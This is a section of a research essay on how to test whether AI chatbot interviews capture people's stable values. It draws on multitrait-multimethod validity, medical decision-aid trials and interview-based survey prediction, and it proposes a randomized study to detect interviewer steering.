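None of the interview studies described so far combined a second interviewer, a comparison group and a follow-up weeks later. Without all three, researchers can't tell a stable value from a lasting effect of the interview. A method for finding stable values should pass seven tests. Researchers should decide before each test what would count as failure, because it is easy to find a standard afterwards that the results meet.

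| Test | What to measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after a delay | Interview the same people again weeks later, without showing them their first cards | A person's two cards are no more alike than cards from two different people |
| Different interviewers and models | Assign people at random to interviewers with different leanings | Weeks later, the groups still differ by more than a limit set in advance |
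| Independent method | Compare the interview with a diary, a questionnaire or a friend's account | The methods agree about one value no better than they agree about two different values |
| Mood and current wants | Interview people on good days and bad ones, and note what they want at the time | Answers follow the mood or the want more closely than they follow the same person's answers on other days |
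| Later choices | Predict people's decisions over the next months, then ask whether they stand by them | Predictions are no better than guesses from age, sex and job, or work just as well for choices people regret |
| Deliberate push | Have some interviewers promote one value without saying so | That value is still higher weeks later than in people whom nobody pushed |
| Endorsement after the conversation has faded | Weeks later, mix each person's card with cards from strangers | People accept strangers' cards about as often as their own |

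These tests check whether values are stable, while the moral graph's six criteria apply to the finished graph. A graph could be detailed, readable and popular with its participants even if half of them would write a different card a month later.

### Agreement between methods

Two measures can agree for the wrong reason. Suppose a chatbot writes detailed cards for talkative people and brief ones for everyone else. Its scores for "family" and "achievement" will then rise and fall together, and both may be the same next month because the same people will still be talkative.

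Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score mixes the trait a researcher wants to measure with the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods, which is convergent validity. Those correlations should also be higher than the correlations between different traits, even when the different traits are measured with the same method, which is discriminant validity.

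In one example, researchers measured 57 people's attitudes towards their fathers, bosses and peers, using both an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Father and boss, both from the interview | 0.64 |
| Father, interview and checklist | 0.40 |
| Peers, interview and checklist | 0.23 |
| Boss, interview and checklist | −0.10 |

Much of the 0.64 probably came from the interview itself. The checklist gave little support for a general attitude towards authority, and the two methods did not agree at all about bosses. Someone who had only the interviews might have concluded from the 0.64 that people have such an attitude.

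Random error also limits how well two measures can agree. The checklist's reliability for bosses was only 0.34, so even an error-free interview could have correlated with it at no more than √0.34, or about 0.58. The observed correlation of −0.10 was far below that limit. For fathers, the reliability was 0.24 and the limit about 0.49, so the observed 0.40 was fairly close to the maximum. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, update the method by estimating this error and removing it before comparing correlations.

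Researchers could apply the same logic to values by measuring benevolence and achievement with both a chatbot interview and a weekly diary. If the interview and the diary correlate at 0.50 on benevolence, while the interview's scores for benevolence and achievement correlate at 0.20, the interview has measured something specific to benevolence. If the two correlations are reversed, it has mostly measured how people come across in interviews. The researchers would have to allow for centring, which lowers correlations between values. Campbell and Fiske expected traits to relate to one another in the same way whatever the method, so the researchers should also check that both methods place benevolence closer to universalism than to power, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

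Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more different. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible, with most real comparisons somewhere in between. Two chatbots that follow the same script and were trained on much of the same text are near the reliability end. A chatbot and the person's sister are much further apart, so if they agree about what the person values, that is better evidence that they are right.

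### Why the usual measures are weak alone

Studies of values interviews have mostly measured whether participants were satisfied, whether they recognized themselves in a summary, and how well a model predicted judgements they made straight afterwards. All three measures come from the same session as the interview, so the interview influences them.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's opinions of the chatbot did not indicate whose priorities had changed. When people recognize their own values in a card, that is weak evidence unless they also reject strangers' cards. Labels collected just after a conversation may reflect only what the conversation suggested.

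These measures are still useful for finding failures early. If a person rejects a card immediately, researchers know without waiting eight weeks that something went wrong.

### What medicine has learned

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. When the best treatment depends on what a patient cares about, doctors can offer a decision aid, such as a leaflet or website that explains the options. Some aids include an exercise, called values clarification, to help patients work out what matters to them. *The Meaning of Screening* summarizes a 2024 update of the Cochrane review of decision aids, which pooled 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. The aids raised patients' knowledge by 12 points out of 100. Aids that included values clarification also made patients more likely to choose in line with their values.

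Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed trials of 43 such exercises. Depending on the exercise, patients listed pros and cons, divided a budget of points between considerations, chose repeatedly between invented treatments, or talked about what mattered to them. Compared with no exercise, the exercises reduced the share of patients whose choices conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one patient in 25. They also reduced decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a decision, by 0.20 standard deviations. Both benefits are modest, and the first estimate comes from only 11 trials.

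The exercises that produced the most matches were forms of multicriteria decision analysis. A patient rates how much each consideration matters to her, and software calculates which treatment best fits her ratings. Researchers then count a match if she chooses a treatment that fits her stated values. Witteman and colleagues warn that these exercises may do better because they resemble the outcome measure. If the software recommends surgery and she picks it, she counts as a match even if her ratings missed what she cares about most. A test of an AI interviewer would have the same problem if researchers showed people their cards and then checked whether the cards predicted their next choice.

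Open discussion, the medical exercise closest to reflective dialogue, did not produce strong results. In one trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, it improved communication about future care but increased distress and had no effect on decisional conflict.

Different exercises can also give different accounts of what matters to people. In a trial of men deciding whether to be screened for prostate cancer, slightly fewer named dying as the most important consideration after choosing between hypothetical options. Rating and ranking the considerations made dying more important. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to have the test. If a method passed the independent-method test, its results would depend less on the format of the questions.

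Researchers disagree about what it means for a choice to match someone's values. Suppose a patient with cancer rates the importance of certainty of cure as 9, a quick recovery as 6 and staying out of hospital as 6. Surgery is better for certainty, and radiotherapy is better for the other two. She should have surgery if a match means getting the option that is best on her top consideration, but radiotherapy if it means getting the option whose advantages have the higher total rating (12 to 9). Either choice would therefore count as a mismatch under one of the definitions.

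*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 earlier reviews and found no consensus on how to measure an informed choice. Some studies compared patients' values with the treatment they received, and others with the treatment they said they would prefer. Some checked only at the group level whether people with certain values tended to choose certain treatments. In two large reviews, fewer than half of the studies also tested what patients knew. A patient who misunderstands the risks can choose in line with her stated values and still end up with a treatment she would have refused had she understood them.

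An exercise can help people choose in line with their values without making them feel clearer about those values. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 current and former cancer patients to imagine having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. Before choosing, one group compared 12 pairs of invented treatments, which software adapted to their earlier answers. Another group ranked six considerations, and a third did no exercise. All three groups felt about equally clear about their values, with averages between 81 and 85 out of 100. But the odds of preferring the treatment that fitted their values were about 2.4 times as high after the adaptive exercise as with no exercise.

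If that result is right, a survey of how clear people feel would miss the benefit. But the result needs caution, because Yılmaz and colleagues devised the measure of matching after collecting the data. They also took people's values from the adaptive exercise in one group and from a ranking in the others, so some of the difference between groups may come from how the values were measured. The exercise also moved people's average treatment preference by more than a point on a ten-point scale. It may have helped them apply values they already had, or it may have changed both their values and their preference.

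The most recent review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay, Osman et al., 2026), is no more conclusive. It found 50 studies of exercises based on measuring preferences, 13 of them experiments. Participants mostly reported good experiences, but the evidence on effectiveness was "limited and mixed". AI researchers should probably expect small effects too, and plan for long follow-ups. In one trial that Witteman and colleagues describe, an exercise reduced regret, but only after a year.

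### The self-consistency ceiling

One natural benchmark for a method's accuracy is how consistently people answer the same questions themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on social issues. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person would. Participants answered the survey themselves after the interview and again two weeks later.

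| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 where an earlier analysis used GPT-4o. The earlier version reported 85%, which, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, was the model's accuracy as a share of people's own consistency, not the percentage of answers it got right. On the same scale, the newer interview result is 87% (69.4 divided by 79.5).

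Dividing by people's consistency makes the result sound better than it is, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. It is more informative to start from that answer and see how much of the remaining distance the interview covers:

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

A two-hour interview took the model halfway from knowing nothing particular about a person to matching that person's own consistency. The interview and survey answers together took it two thirds of the way. Survey answers alone did as well as the interview alone, at 69.3%.

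A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so people's consistency is not a true ceiling on a model's accuracy. If a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time, her answers on two days will match only about 79% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the kidney choices. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 88% of the time, but this would not mean that it understood her better than she understood herself.

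Even perfect prediction would not show that a model had found someone's values. Many survey questions are about circumstances, and a model can answer them correctly without learning what the person cares about. For example, it can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. People's answers also reflect their prejudices, habits and misunderstandings, which a good predictor reproduces. If a model correctly predicts that a father will keep playing his video game past midnight, it may have learned only his momentary preference.

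Park and colleagues' participants also played economic games for real money, deciding for instance how much to share with a stranger. The interviews did not help the model predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with only demographic facts, about the same as predicting the average choice for everybody. Unstable preferences can't explain the failure, because participants' choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The model may also be at fault, since its choices were closer than people's to what would earn the most money. In either case, a method could do well on a questionnaire retest and still fail to predict people's later choices.

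### A study that could separate stability, steering and noise

One experiment could cover several of the tests. Suppose researchers randomly assign 900 adults to three groups of 300. One group talks with a chatbot that leans towards duty and another with a chatbot that leans towards freedom. The control group spends the same time planning a holiday with a chatbot and has no values interview.

Neither interviewer recommends anything, but they ask different follow-up questions. If the father mentions his late nights, the duty interviewer asks who was relying on him the next morning, while the freedom interviewer asks when he last had an evening to himself.

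Everyone fills in a separate questionnaire before the session, right after it, and one and eight weeks later. It gives a score from −5 (freedom matters far more to the person) to +5 (duty matters far more). Each time, people answer two differently worded versions so that the researchers can estimate how much of the variation is noise. The table shows five patterns they might find, with invented numbers.

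| Gap between the duty and freedom groups (straight after / one week / eight weeks) | Correlation between the two versions on the same day | Correlation between one week and eight weeks | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Stability |
| 1.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Passing steering of otherwise stable values |
| 1.6 / 1.4 / 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Lasting steering |
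| 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Noise |
| 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Changes that differ from person to person |

Stable values and lasting steering by an interviewer have the same retest correlation, 0.75, so a researcher with one interviewer and a good retest score could not tell them apart. The researchers should also calculate the correlation within each group. If they pooled the two interviewed groups, a lasting gap between them would raise the correlation and make successful steering look like extra stability.

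In the noise pattern, people's values may be steady. Dividing 0.35 by 0.40 gives 0.88, so nearly all the inconsistency is already present on a single day, and the questionnaire is too crude to measure any one person's values well. In the last pattern, the same division gives 0.50, so something about the people has changed between the two dates. It could be their values or only their moods, since both versions of the questionnaire pick up the same mood on the same day. The control group helps distinguish the two, because its correlations should drop within the first week and then level off if moods are responsible, but keep falling if people are slowly changing their minds.

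The control group also makes it possible to detect an influence that the two interviewers share. Suppose both interviewed groups end up 0.5 points above the control group. The interviewers' opposite leanings have produced no difference between the two groups, but being interviewed has still pushed people towards duty. If the retest correlation is 0.75 among people who were interviewed and 0.60 among those who weren't, the interview may have helped people settle on an answer. If both figures are 0.75, the interview made their answers no more stable.

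To conclude that there is no lasting steering, the researchers need enough people to rule out a gap that would matter. Say scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and 200 people remain in each group at eight weeks. The margin of error for the gap is then

1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/200) ≈ 0.29

An observed gap of 0.1 could reflect a true gap anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. If the researchers had set 0.5 in advance as the largest acceptable gap, the interview would pass. With only 50 people in each group, the margin of error would be 0.59 and the true gap could be as large as 0.7, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the gap is small. People who disliked the interview may also be the ones who drop out, so the researchers should compare the early answers of those who left with those of people who stayed.

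A few additions would cover the remaining tests. Participants could note their mood and what they want at each session, and report one real decision and how they feel about it afterwards. A friend could fill in the questionnaire about them. At eight weeks, participants could say in their own words what matters to them before picking out their own card from a set. The other cards should come from people who had the same interviewer, because participants might otherwise recognize their card by the interviewer's style. The study would need a fourth group to test the effect of deliberate persuasion. That group's interviewer would openly argue for one value in some sessions and hide its aim in others.

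These tests are feasible. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for a two-hour interview and the first round of surveys. At that rate, the first session for 900 people would cost $54,000, and the follow-ups would add to that.

### When a perfect retest score is a bad sign

In eight weeks, some of the 900 participants will have a child, lose a parent or quit a job. If a method returns the same card as before for each of them, it may be missing changes that matter. A method can get a perfect retest score without having found stable values. Participants may remember what they said last time, the software may copy the old card from user memory, or the card may be so vague ("being a good person") that it would still apply after almost any change in a person's values.

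One check is to compare people who have had an eventful two months with people who haven't. If the two cards match for 85% of people with quiet lives and 60% of those who have been through something important, the method seems to respond to what happens to people. A match rate of 98% in both groups would be suspicious but not conclusive, because people often keep their values through large upheavals, and a few weeks may be too soon for any change to appear.

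Deciding which changes an AI system should follow is harder. Keswani and colleagues say it depends on whether the person has been learning or was only tired or distracted. Some existing training techniques give more weight to a person's latest choices, which suits someone who has been learning, while others treat inconsistent answers as errors, which suits someone who was distracted. For someone whose views are still forming, Keswani and colleagues suggest presenting more cases and waiting.

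To find out why people changed, researchers could show them their old and new cards without dates and ask which is the better description and what the other leaves out. The mother who used to prize obedience would presumably pick the newer card and explain that she had only wanted her son to be safe. Someone who says "I must have been in a foul mood" is describing noise. A reason that repeats the interviewer's wording suggests that the interviewer steered the person, although people can also learn something true from a phrase they were given.

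People can't reliably report their own reasons, so this evidence needs a second check. Comparing the randomly assigned groups provides one, though it can't show why any particular person changed. Suppose that after eight weeks, 30 of the 200 people in the duty group have moved towards duty and can explain why, but only 5 of the 200 in the freedom group have done so. The interviewer's leaning must have produced many of those changes, however good the explanations sound. If the numbers are 16 and 14, experience outside the interview is a more likely cause.

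How much change to accept also depends on what the measurement is for. Campbell and Fiske noted that what one tester treats as unwanted bias, another may want to measure as a trait. Marsh and colleagues accordingly allow researchers to study differences between occasions rather than treat them only as error. A person's change of mind is unwanted variation for a developer who needs one fixed alignment target for training, but an assistant that works for the same person for ten years has to notice it. Its makers should therefore report how well it does with both people who have changed and people who have not.
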